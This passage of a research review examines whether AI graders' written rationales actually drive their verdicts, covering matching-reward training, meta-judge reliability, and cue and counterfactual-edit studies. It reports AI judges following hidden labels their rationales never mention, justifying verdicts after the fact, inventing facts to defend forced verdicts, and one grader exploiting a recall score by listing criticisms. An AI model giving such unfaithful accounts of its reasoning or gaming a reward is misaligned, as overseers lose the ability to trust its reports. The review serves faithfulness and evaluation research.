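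That seems right for answers with a clear error but less convincing for the rest. On HelpSteer3, where the references come from human reviews, GPT-5's figure rises to 11.7%, and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2, another strong model, reaches 29.5%. Models might also converge because they were trained on similar text. Binghai Wang and colleagues found that even the best models recovered only about 40% of the reasons on human checklists. Their test is harder because it requires every point, not only the decisive ones, but models that score 40% could still be giving many valid reasons that people didn't mention.

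People don't always agree either. The same researchers had three annotators review each of 350 pairs for a creative writing test set and removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, leaving only 207. This makes the test set cleaner, but it also removes the cases where matching a single reference makes least sense.

The other two methods penalize a grader less for giving a valid reason that isn't in the reference. Zongqi Wang and colleagues still give a full point for the verdict, and Binghai Wang and colleagues give partial credit if some of the grader's other reasons match.

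### How reliable the meta-judges are

Each of these methods uses a model to decide whether two rationales agree. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often use language models as judges but rarely check the judgments. The three teams did check them, though mostly on small samples.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues labelled 49 rationales by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several ways of predicting those labels. When GPT-5-mini judged the rationales without seeing the human comments, it was right on 24 of the 49, about as accurate as guessing. When it used F1 to compare the key arguments in the rationales with those in the human comments, it was right on 42, or 85.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. With only 49 cases, the true accuracy of the chosen method, GPT-5-mini with F1, could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%, but the benefit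 of having a reference is too large to be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result in that test, 46 out of 49, when scoring recall over all the human arguments. But the grader learned to exploit recall by writing long lists of criticisms. A test on a fixed sample of ordinary rationales therefore can't show how well a scoring method will work once a grader is trained to maximise the score.

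Research outside grading also suggests that models are too generous when they judge reasoning without a reference. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct, then deleted some of the middle steps. They asked three models to score how complete the remaining reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average score was 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 2.91 from o4-mini and 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with a reference score of 2.17.

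GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, but with access to the original solution and the deleted steps. The same model therefore graded much more strictly when given the missing steps. This supports using references in all three training methods, although the reference scores still come from a model rather than a human standard.

Mittal and Arike also replaced single steps with illogical ones. The models noticed the problem in 83% to 95% of cases when shown the altered step and what came before it. When given a whole solution, they found the exact step in only 56% to 68% of cases, and they reported an error in 40% to 55% of solutions that had none. The study covers only mathematics and uses one prompt per task. Its models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. It measures faithfulness by whether the steps are logical and complete, not by whether the model's answer depended on them.

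Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's decisions with those of human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs, and Gemini achieved an F1 of 0.904. Gemini estimated that 60% of the grader's rationales in this test matched the references. If that is right, a meta-judge that accepted every rationale would score about 0.75. So Gemini seems to recognise a match much as people do. But the references in this check were based on human reviews, so the check doesn't test the references that Gemini wrote from a label alone.

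Gemini was too expensive to use throughout training, so Lai and colleagues replaced it with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They chose it because it agreed most closely with Gemini, with F1 scores between 83.5% and 90.7% on three benchmarks. The grader therefore learns from GPT-OSS-120B's approximation of Gemini's decisions, and most of its references also come from Gemini.

Binghai Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of evaluator matters by scoring the same graders with two models, an Alibaba model and DeepSeek-R1. The results were almost identical, with a correlation (R²) of 0.983. However, this compares each grader's average over many pairs, so random errors on individual pairs largely cancel out, and errors that both evaluators make don't show up. These errors can still matter in training, where the score for each rationale affects what the grader learns from it.

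Another weakness of R-Align's benchmark is that Gemini 3 Pro both writes the references and decides which rationales match them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a grader, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three datasets, at 1.6%, 1.7% and 5.6%. Skill at grading could explain these low rates, though less easily on PPE-Preference, where its rate was 1.6% but its verdicts were right only 62.7% of the time, less often than those of most other models. The low rate there may partly reflect a resemblance between Gemini's rationales and the references it wrote, and a grader trained on those references could benefit in the same way.

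## What better matching scores and better training results show

All three methods made graders write reasons that agree more closely with the references. Mimicry would also produce this result, because the training rewards agreement. But the papers also report that the graders' verdicts became more accurate, and that models trained on those verdicts improved. If training had changed only the graders' wording, their verdicts would have stayed the same, so it must also have changed how they reach those verdicts. It may have made them rely on better reasons, or it may have improved their judgment in a way that doesn't depend on the written reasons.

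### Before training

Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that graders often gave flawed reasons for correct verdicts even before matching training. How often this happens varies between graders of similar accuracy. In Lai and colleagues' tests, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

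Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's agreement with the human reasons was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, but its agreement with the human reasons was much lower.

A grader can therefore often pick the right answer without writing down the reason people gave for it. It may still have relied on the reasons it did write. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how hard this is to tell. A user asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly says 6.62 hours. Answer B divides where it should multiply and arrives at about five minutes. In one attempt at judging this pair, Qwen3-8B found B's error and picked A. In another, it wrote that five minutes was "factually correct" but still picked A, largely because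 A used the standard rounded speed of light.

The verdict stayed the same even though the two rationales disagreed about whether B was correct. This could be a bypass, in which the model had already chosen A. But the verdict may have followed from the second rationale, which also gives some reasons for preferring A.

### Training on verdicts alone

Rewarding a grader only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B once with an outcome reward and once with R-Align, keeping the other training settings the same.

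| Test set | Measure | Untrained | Outcome reward | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Spurious share of correct verdicts | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | Correct verdicts | 87.9% | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Spurious share of correct verdicts | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE-Preference | Correct verdicts | 65.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
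| PPE-Preference | Spurious share of correct verdicts | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

With the outcome reward, the grader became slightly more accurate on all three test sets, while its reasons came to match the reference reasons less closely. The smaller Qwen3-8B barely showed this effect. Its spurious correctness rose by about one point on RewardBench 2 and two on PPE-Preference, and fell by about one on HelpSteer3.

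Binghai Wang and colleagues saw a similar drift when outcome-only training lowered their grader's agreement with human checklists from 25.1% to 21.1%. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label flaws in each reason, and the share labeled as praising one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. *RightDiff* (2026), a paper on a later matching method, also reports that over 200 training steps, a grader trained only on verdicts earned about as much outcome reward as one trained on verdicts and reasons, while the agreement of the verdict-only grader's reasons steadily fell.

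Binghai Wang and colleagues think the one-sided praise suggests that the grader often picks the winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, but a grader could also notice only that answer B is more detailed, write that down, and vote for B because of it. Its verdict would then depend on its rationale, though a shallow one. The drift shows that a grader can keep or even improve its accuracy while writing fewer of the reasons people would give.

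In one case that shows the drift, a user wants a list of moves for a fighting-game character. The human checklist has three complaints about answer B: it calls the setting "streets of anger" instead of "streets of rage", it mixes list formats, and it leaves out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the grader's reasons included the missing section. After outcome-only training, they included none of the three complaints and instead cited A's tidy formatting and B's misspelling of the character's name. After training with the matching reward, they included all three. The misspelling is a real error, though, so the outcome-only grader's score of zero understates the quality of its reasons.

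### Training on matching reasons

The matching reward reversed this drift. With R-Align, the 14-billion-parameter grader's spurious correctness fell well below its starting level on all three test sets. Binghai Wang and colleagues' reward raised agreement with human checklists to 37.2%, cut one-sided praise to 0.05% of reasons, and raised the share of reasons that cite specific evidence to 98.7%.

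One would expect these results from mimicry. The human checklists list only problems, so a reason that only praises the winner can't match anything on them. A grader would learn to stop writing such reasons whether or not it had changed how it judges. Training could likewise change the vocabulary that Zongqi Wang and colleagues counted without changing how the grader judges. Their grader used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for one trained only on verdicts. It wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

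Results on a new kind of task are more informative, because a grader that had only learned what HelpSteer3 annotators tend to write should match people less well on that task. Binghai Wang and colleagues tested their graders on creative writing, using reasons from a different group of annotators.

| Grader | HelpSteer3 checklists | Creative writing checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.1% | 23.9% |
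| Outcome reward | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Matching reward | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The matching reward added 12.1 points over the untrained grader on HelpSteer3 but only 1.4 on creative writing. With 207 creative writing cases, the smaller gain could easily be chance. If so, most of what the grader learned was specific to HelpSteer3, such as which faults its annotators usually mention.

The matching reward looks better when compared with outcome-only training than with the untrained model. Outcome-only training lost 7.1 points on creative writing, so the grader trained with the matching reward finished 8.5 points ahead there, over half of its 16.1-point lead on HelpSteer3. The matching reward also requires a correct verdict, so it may have created some of the same pressure towards shallow reasons, which better judgment then offset. If so, the grader learned something general that the comparison with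 the untrained model doesn't show.

Both interpretations are plausible, and the data can't distinguish between them. They are also only about what the grader writes, not whether its verdict depends on what it writes.

Agreement with people can also rise without training on reference reasons. Sun and colleagues trained graders to prefer rationales that make true claims, cover the important differences between the answers, and support the verdict. Other language models scored the rationales on these points without seeing any human reasons. Agreement with the human checklists, measured by average precision, still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. So a higher matching score may partly reflect better judgment, and doesn't by itself show mimicry.

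### More accurate verdicts

Binghai Wang and colleagues report the largest gains in accuracy. They tested their graders on RM-Bench, which measures whether graders notice subtle differences and avoid being swayed by attractive style, and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their 14-billion-parameter grader averaged 76.8% across the two benchmarks when trained with the outcome reward alone and 82.9% when trained with the matching reward. The 30-billion-parameter grader's average rose from 80.3% to 84.6% with the same change.

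Zongqi Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter grader did better with a matching reward than without one on all seven benchmarks, though the gains were small. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores behind the first figure average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points. With the same correction, rewarding matches after wrong verdicts lowers the average by 0.6 points rather than 2.0.

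Lai and colleagues found little change in accuracy except on RewardBench 2, where their larger grader gained 3.9 points over outcome-only training. On PPE-Preference, that grader was right 65.7% of the time with either reward, but the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale rose from 35.6% to 48.1%. We would expect this result if the grader had learned to mimic the reference reasons without relying on them. However, PPE-Preference may leave little room to improve accuracy, since even the most accurate model in the paper was right only 69.8% of the time.

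Sun and colleagues tested the smaller R-Align grader themselves. It averaged 60.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, about the same as the 60.9% of a model of the same size that they trained only on verdicts. The two graders had different training data and methods, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests R-Align's advantage is not very robust. The R-Align grader also changed its verdict on 27.8% of HelpSteer3 pairs when Sun and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, compared with 32.1% for the untrained model. Some of these changes may be random, because the grader's output varies from run to run. Still, the order of the answers is not a sensible reason to prefer one, and much of its influence seems to remain after training on reference reasons.

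Where accuracy improved, the obvious explanation is that the graders wrote better reasons and relied on them to reach better verdicts. Binghai Wang and colleagues' results fit this, since their gains were larger on JudgeBench, where a grader often has to work something out, than on RM-Bench. Compared with outcome-only training, their 14-billion-parameter grader made 30% fewer errors on JudgeBench and 19% fewer on RM-Bench. Their larger grader made 26% and 15% fewer.

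But the gains could also come from better shared representations. As a grader processes the two answers, it forms internal activations that can affect both its reasons and its verdict. Training it to write that answer B is cold may make those activations represent coldness more accurately. The grader could then make a better choice before writing anything, so its verdict would improve even if it didn't depend on the written reasons at all.

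A matching reward also lets a grader learn from more of its training data. Binghai Wang's and Zongqi Wang's teams both use GRPO with eight attempts at each pair. If a grader has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt, all eight will be right 43% of the time. With an outcome reward, all eight then get the same reward, so the grader learns nothing from them. With a matching reward, some attempts still get a higher reward because their reasons match the reference reasons more closely.

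Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this extra signal is useful. They trained a grader to prefer better-reasoned judgments over others with the same correct verdict. Adding these comparisons to outcome-only training raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that the grader judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, and the share on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6%. The new comparisons did not indicate which verdict was right, so the grader's verdicts must have improved because it was learning about reasons. This is good evidence that such training affects more than the text the grader writes. But the improvement is consistent with both shared representations and verdicts that depend on the reasons, and the grader also had more training data.

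In Zongqi Wang and colleagues' method, the improvement might also come from text that the matching reward doesn't cover. Their graders start from models that write out long reasoning before answering, and the reward applies only to the critique at the end. A grader could reach a better verdict in the earlier reasoning and then report it in the critique. Its verdict would depend on that reasoning, not on the reasons in the critique that match the reference.

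### Rewarding only the reasons

The contradictions between reasons and verdicts described earlier are better evidence of whether graders rely on their reasons than the accuracy scores are. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the grader's verdicts contradicted its reasons in 7.8% of cases, and they concluded that the outcome reward was essential.

More encouragingly, the verdict didn't contradict the reasons in the remaining 92% of cases, even though training didn't reward consistency between them. The grader may have learned to follow its reasons in pretraining, or something else may have produced both the reasons and the verdict. It would help to know how often the grader contradicted itself before this training, since a similar rate would mean that the training hadn't weakened the connection between its reasons and verdicts.

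In a partly similar experiment, Zongqi Wang and colleagues dropped the outcome reward for half of their HelpSteer3 pairs and relied only on MetaRM, their model for predicting the reward. One grader averaged 55.8%, compared with 55.5% under their usual method. Another averaged 61.4% instead of 63.6%, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped to 35.6%, below the 41.0% it scored before training. MetaRM's predictions also reflect whether the verdict is right, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rewarding reasons alone. The paper doesn't report how often the verdicts contradicted the reasons.

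*RightDiff* found that adding a matching reward to an outcome reward worked poorly, because the grader still earned some reward for plausible commentary when it picked the wrong winner. But Binghai Wang and colleagues got slightly better accuracy from adding the two rewards than from multiplying them.

### Models trained on the verdicts

All three teams also used their graders to train other models. In Lai and colleagues' setup, the grader compares each new answer with a reference answer from another model, and the new answer earns +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't. The grader's reasons don't directly affect this reward. If a model trained this way improves more with one grader than with another, the graders' verdicts must differ.

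Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several graders and tested it on eight benchmarks. With the smaller grader, the average score was 59.7 for R-Align and 57.6 for outcome-only training. With the larger grader, the scores were 61.7 and 59.4. R-Align scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, lower in three and the same in one.

Training with the smaller R-Align grader produced lower scores than training with the outcome-only grader on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (26.9 versus 30.3), and on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations (51.7 versus 55.0). With the larger R-Align grader, the score was slightly lower on the coding test LiveCodeBench (49.4 versus 50.1). R-Align gained 4.3 to 6.4 points on WildBench and Arena-Hard v2, where language models score the answers. On mathematics, it mostly made the drop in scores smaller. The model's AIME 2025 score fell from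 67.6 before this training to 64.2 with the smaller R-Align grader and 58.3 with the outcome-only one.

The two smaller graders were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 73.1% and 72.9%, yet one produced a better model. Their verdicts probably differed most on the answers the model wrote during training, which ordinary benchmarks don't cover. The difference in training results is hard to explain if R-Align changed only the text of the rationales, but it doesn't show that the verdicts depended on that text, because better shared representations would also make a grader harder to exploit.

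Binghai Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with their grader and with an outcome-only grader, then tested both versions on Arena Hard v2. On difficult prompts, the scores were 21.2% with their grader and 19.1% with the outcome-only grader, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference was clear on creative writing, at 69.1% and 62.0%. Yet on creative writing, their grader's agreement with human reasons had barely improved on the untrained model's. The trained model may have benefited mainly because the matching reward prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused, rather than because the grader had learned many new reasons.

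Zongqi Wang and colleagues directly compared a model trained with their grader to one trained with an outcome-only grader. Averaged over four judge models, the first won 52.3% of comparisons and the second won 39.4%. The margin ranged from 5 to 23 points across judges. The winning model also wrote shorter answers, so a bias towards longer answers can't explain the result.

They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise programming answers using only the points in a critique. The revised answers passed HumanEval+ 87.2% of the time with critiques from their grader and 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-only grader. Their grader's critiques therefore contain more usable information about the answers. A grader that relied on them would probably judge better, but the test measures how Gemini used the critiques, not how the grader used them.

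Lai and colleagues calculated how closely a grader's scores correlate with the average performance of the model it trains. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96 on the three test sets for the F-Score, which counts only correct verdicts with matching reasons, compared with between 0.22 and 0.38 for accuracy alone.

This rests on only seven graders, six of which are versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (each model untrained, trained on verdicts and trained with R-Align). The seventh, RRM-32B, has ordinary accuracy but a very low F-Score, and it produced the worst model. Without RRM-32B, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for the F-Score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The F-Score still has the higher correlation on every test set, but most of the large gap between the two measures comes from RRM-32B.

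Even a perfect correlation would not show that graders rely on their reasons. Stronger graders tend to write better reasons and give better verdicts, but neither improvement has to cause the other. The F-Score may be useful for choosing a grader for training even if the grader doesn't use its reasons.

### The missing test

None of the three matching-reward papers or their appendices reports an experiment that changes a grader's reasons while keeping the answers fixed. The papers still often use causal language. Lai and colleagues describe their reward as encouraging "valid causal analysis", but their meta-judge only compares texts. Binghai Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a grader's reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it, and propose better agreement with human reasons as the remedy.

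Zongqi Wang and colleagues discuss what they call causal alignment in an appendix. They use "causality" to mean the criteria that matter for a comparison and how much weight each deserves. A critique can state these correctly without affecting the verdict. They cite the differences in word frequency as important evidence, but word choice is one of the first things that mimicry would change.

Sun and colleagues come closest to a causal test. They made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the grader's rationale changed its assessment of that issue. Their training raised how often this happened from 64.5% to 88.9% in one model and from 87.2% to 93.4% in another. These graders' reasons clearly respond to the answers' content. But the edit changes the input, so the grader could update its reasons and its verdict separately. Sun and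 colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

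## Editing the input or the stated reason to see whether the verdict changes

A counterfactual edit changes one thing that a grader reads and nothing else. If the verdict changes, the edited part probably influenced it. Sun and colleagues edited the answers. Other researchers have edited cues that should not affect the verdict, such as a label naming an answer's author, and a few have edited the reasoning.

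Cue edits and rationale edits test different things. Suppose we add "written by a human expert" to answer B in the presentation example, and the grader switches from A to B while writing only about tone. The label influenced the verdict, but as with the misleading cues in the medical study, it may have done so through a rationale that never mentions it. To find out, we would have to keep the answers and the label the same and change what the grader wrote about tone.

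### Labels that change verdicts but don't appear in the reasons

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached labels giving each text's date or type of author, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini went from 58% to 42%. None of the rationales mentioned a label. Instead, they cited qualities of the chosen text, like clarity and completeness.

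A follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six graders with six kinds of label. Swapping the dates on stories moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but its rationales never mentioned the dates. Two graders did mention the dates when judging factual answers: Qwen3-235B in 57% of its rationales and Gemma-3-27B in 46%. Swapping the dates still moved their choices by 32 and 37 points. They also mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity in 46% and 25% of rationales, but those labels moved their choices by at most three points. A grader can therefore follow a cue without mentioning it, or mention a cue that has almost no effect on its choices.

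Some of these labels may be relevant. A 1950 explanation of a scientific topic may well be out of date, and a sensible reader might trust an expert more than an unknown author. That could justify some of the labels' influence on factual questions, but it wouldn't explain why the rationales don't mention it.

The order of the output matters more for judging whether graders rely on their reasons. Both papers' prompts ask for the chosen answer first and the reason second, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. These experiments show that explanations written after a verdict often omit something that affected it, but they can't measure how far a grader relies on reasons it writes first.

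### Labels on equally good summaries

Tapwal and colleagues, who proposed locking a grader's notes before it scores, tested cues on five open graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases, so neither was meant to be better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92.

In the "true" condition, a label named a language model as the author of summary 1 and an older, extractive program as the author of summary 2. The "flipped" condition reversed the labels, and the "placebo" condition used labels that looked credible but carried no information. With the ordinary prompt, which never produced a tie, the graders preferred summary 1 this many times in 1,000:

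| Grader | No labels | True | Flipped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the graders weren't simply following them. A grader that favoured language models would have moved towards summary 1 under the true labels and towards summary 2 under the flipped ones. All five graders moved towards summary 1 in both cases. The paper reports randomising the order of the summaries, so a preference for whichever came first shouldn't explain this, and the cause is unclear.

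The paper's main measure of anchoring, meaning how far a label pulls the verdicts, hides this pattern. It is a ratio:

anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

F is the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, O is the increase for the other summary, and T is the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero. Under the true labels, every grader scored 1.00 with the ordinary prompt. With locked notes, Qwen's score was still nearly as bad, at 0.77, even though the label had much less effect on its verdicts. Verdicts for the favoured summary rose only from 58 to 68 in 1,000, compared with a rise from 460 to 750 without locking.

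The ratio can also be near zero when the labels have a large effect. With the flipped labels and the ordinary prompt, the graders scored about zero because the labels now favoured summary 2, but the verdicts moved 26 to 49 percentage points towards summary 1.

The graders' explanations changed even when their verdicts didn't. The paper reports a difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale where 0 means identical. Unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on that scale, so these figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. Mistral shifted its wording towards the label in about 43% of cases and Llama in 25–35%. The other three graders did so in 10% or fewer.

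In another condition, the graders judged each pair under flipped labels and then saw the true labels. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt, 76–82% with a prompt that listed criteria to consider, and only 5–22% with locked notes.

Mistral preferred summary 1 every time under both true and flipped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the true labels replaced the flipped ones. The labels alone can't explain these changes. Mistral may have changed its verdicts because a correction implies that the first one was wrong. Asking it to judge again without revealing anything would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

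Locking also made the graders much more likely to call a tie. Without labels, they called a tie for 82–94% of pairs. That is the right verdict for most of these pairs, but a grader that always called a tie would never revise a verdict either. To judge how useful locking is, we'd also need to know how often locked graders find the better summary when there is one.

The comparison also changes the order of the output. With the ordinary template and the one that lists criteria, the grader gives its verdict before its explanation, while the locked grader writes its notes first. Some or all of the benefit could therefore come from writing the notes first rather than from locking them. The locking template also keeps the document, both summaries and their labels in the prompt, so the grader could still reach its verdict without using its notes. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't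 repeat the runs with different random seeds. The drop in revisions is too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure caused it.

Giving graders a list of criteria did not stop style from affecting their verdicts. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, graders with the list shifted towards that summary by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt and at most 2 points with locked notes.

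### Whether silence about a cue shows unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers read too much into these omissions. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that pointed to a different answer from the model's original one. When the hint changed a small model's answer, the written reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Many researchers would call that reasoning unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava argue that it may only be incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that shaped an answer.

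Zaman and Srivastava first sampled the reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts was close to 90%. For hints in the question's metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts barely raised that chance for the small models. They think this difference shows that the professor's opinion was shaping the reasoning all along. That's possible, but the chance of at least one mention can only go up with more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one mention, but someone checking a grader usually reads only one rationale.

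Their mediation analysis is stronger evidence. It splits a hint's effect into a part that goes straight from the question to the answer and a part that passes through the written reasoning. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

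For a grader, the hint could be the expert label on answer B. Suppose the grader gives B a 20% chance of winning without the label. Adding the label but keeping the old rationale raises that chance to 35%. Leaving the label out but using the rationale the grader wrote with the label present raises it from 20% to 55%. The label's direct effect is then 15 points and its indirect effect is 35 points. Most of its influence passes through the rationale, even if the rationale never mentions the label.

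When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three datasets, looking only at reasoning that didn't appear to mention the hint. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma. Hints in the metadata, which give the answer away, had mostly direct effects.

This result has two problems. First, the model used to detect mentions of a hint in the reasoning had a precision of only 36% and a recall of only 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. Second, written reasoning sometimes states its answer. If the hinted reasoning includes "so the answer is B", a model could copy that answer without using any of the reasons before it, and this would still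 count as an indirect effect.

Even so, the basic point seems right, and it limits what cue tests can show about graders that reason before giving a verdict. It doesn't apply to graders that give the verdict first, as they do in both of Marioriyad's studies and under Tapwal and colleagues' ordinary prompt.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as mentioning a cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three methods to classify the same texts from 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a reasoning model's answer. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint, and adding a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%.

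The gap was largest for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under Claude. Much of the disagreement is over whether a model that mentions a hint also treats it as a reason. But Claude also only read the text, so even its stricter figure doesn't measure whether the model's answer depended on the hint.

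This matters more for the follow-up's 57% and 46% figures than for *The Silent Judge*, where no rationale mentioned a label. Another classifier might have given quite different numbers for those two graders.

### Changing something that should matter

A grader's verdict should change if we reverse the facts it is meant to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of grading rubrics, tested this by reversing whether the response met the criterion while keeping the conversation and the criterion the same. The verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. According to the paper, unclear criteria or badly made responses may explain some of the failures. If this grader relies on reasons, many of those reasons must be wrong.

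In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open-weight models to name the legal authority they were relying on in each case, and the models named the right one in 67–100% of cases. The researchers then kept the facts of each case but swapped the authority the decision was supposed to rest on. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, the model first has to decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.

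The verdict changed in 30–77% of cases involving the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) or the US Supreme Court (SCOTUS), and in 43–50% of cases about clauses in confidentiality agreements. It changed in only 0–22% of cases in CaseHOLD, where a model picks the legal holding that fits an excerpt from a US decision.

The paper is about whether models rely on the authorities they name, but it swaps the authority in the prompt, and the model then writes new reasoning about the new authority. Like Sun and colleagues' edits, this changes the input, so it doesn't directly test whether the verdict depends on the stated reasoning.

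An unchanged verdict can also be correct, because the facts may violate neither article or both. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the right answers for the two articles differ. The verdict changed in 21–53% of the Convention cases and 33–67% of the Supreme Court cases. A perfect model would change its verdict every time, but a model that considers the article and sometimes misjudges it would do so less often. If it judges each article correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will change its verdict in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), since two wrong verdicts also differ.

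Qwen3-8B was right on 89% of the Convention cases in the main sample. If that accuracy carried over, it should have changed its verdict in about 80% of the cases where the answers differ, but it did so in 48%. This suggests that something other than the named article often decided the verdict.

The comparisons with other edits are less clear. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed 14–23% of verdicts on the main Convention task, compared with 31–59% for swapping the article. But swapping in a made-up authority with no legal standing changed more verdicts than swapping the article did, 43% compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B and 52% compared with 31% for Qwen3-14B. Each figure is based on about 30 cases, and the 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31% runs from 14% to 48%.

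CaseHOLD shows why a reason can seem not to matter. The researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text, which may be enough to identify the right holding. Similarly, if we delete "B reads like a textbook" from a grader's rationale that also says "A comforts the user", the verdict may stay the same because the remaining sentence is enough to support it.

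In another test from the paper, the researchers added a fake registry note to the facts, telling the model to find a violation. The models gave that verdict in 73–96% of cases, but in many of those they would have done so without the note. The verdict differed from the same model's verdict without the note in only 19–41% of cases. Edit tests therefore need to compare each new verdict with the original.

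### Replacing the reasoning

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to what we need for graders. Sadhu and colleagues have a model write an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a filled-in rubric, and then a decision. They edit the structure so that it implies a new correct decision, but leave the input alone. If the model doesn't change its decision, it must be basing that decision on something else, most likely the input. They report that, across twelve models and four benchmarks, the decision often stayed the same after the edit.

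This test gives a clear result when the grader uses a checklist, because a fixed rule determines the decision from the checklist. A free-text rationale is harder to test, because a careful grader could still prefer A after we change one of four reasons for preferring it.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, replaced a whole justification. The model, LLaDA-8B, checks factual claims against evidence and gives a verdict and a short justification. It is a diffusion model, so it can fill in words anywhere in the text, in any order. This let Devasier set a wrong verdict in advance and have the model fill in a justification around it.

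In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In the rest, the model defended the wrong verdict, mostly with bad logic and sometimes with invented facts. In one case, the claim was that Amy Coney Barrett joined the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, and the model wrote that the real date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

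Devasier then hid words such as "true" and "supported" in these justifications, gave them back to the model, and had it give only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by people and 86–89% when it wrote its own normally. He concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the justification.

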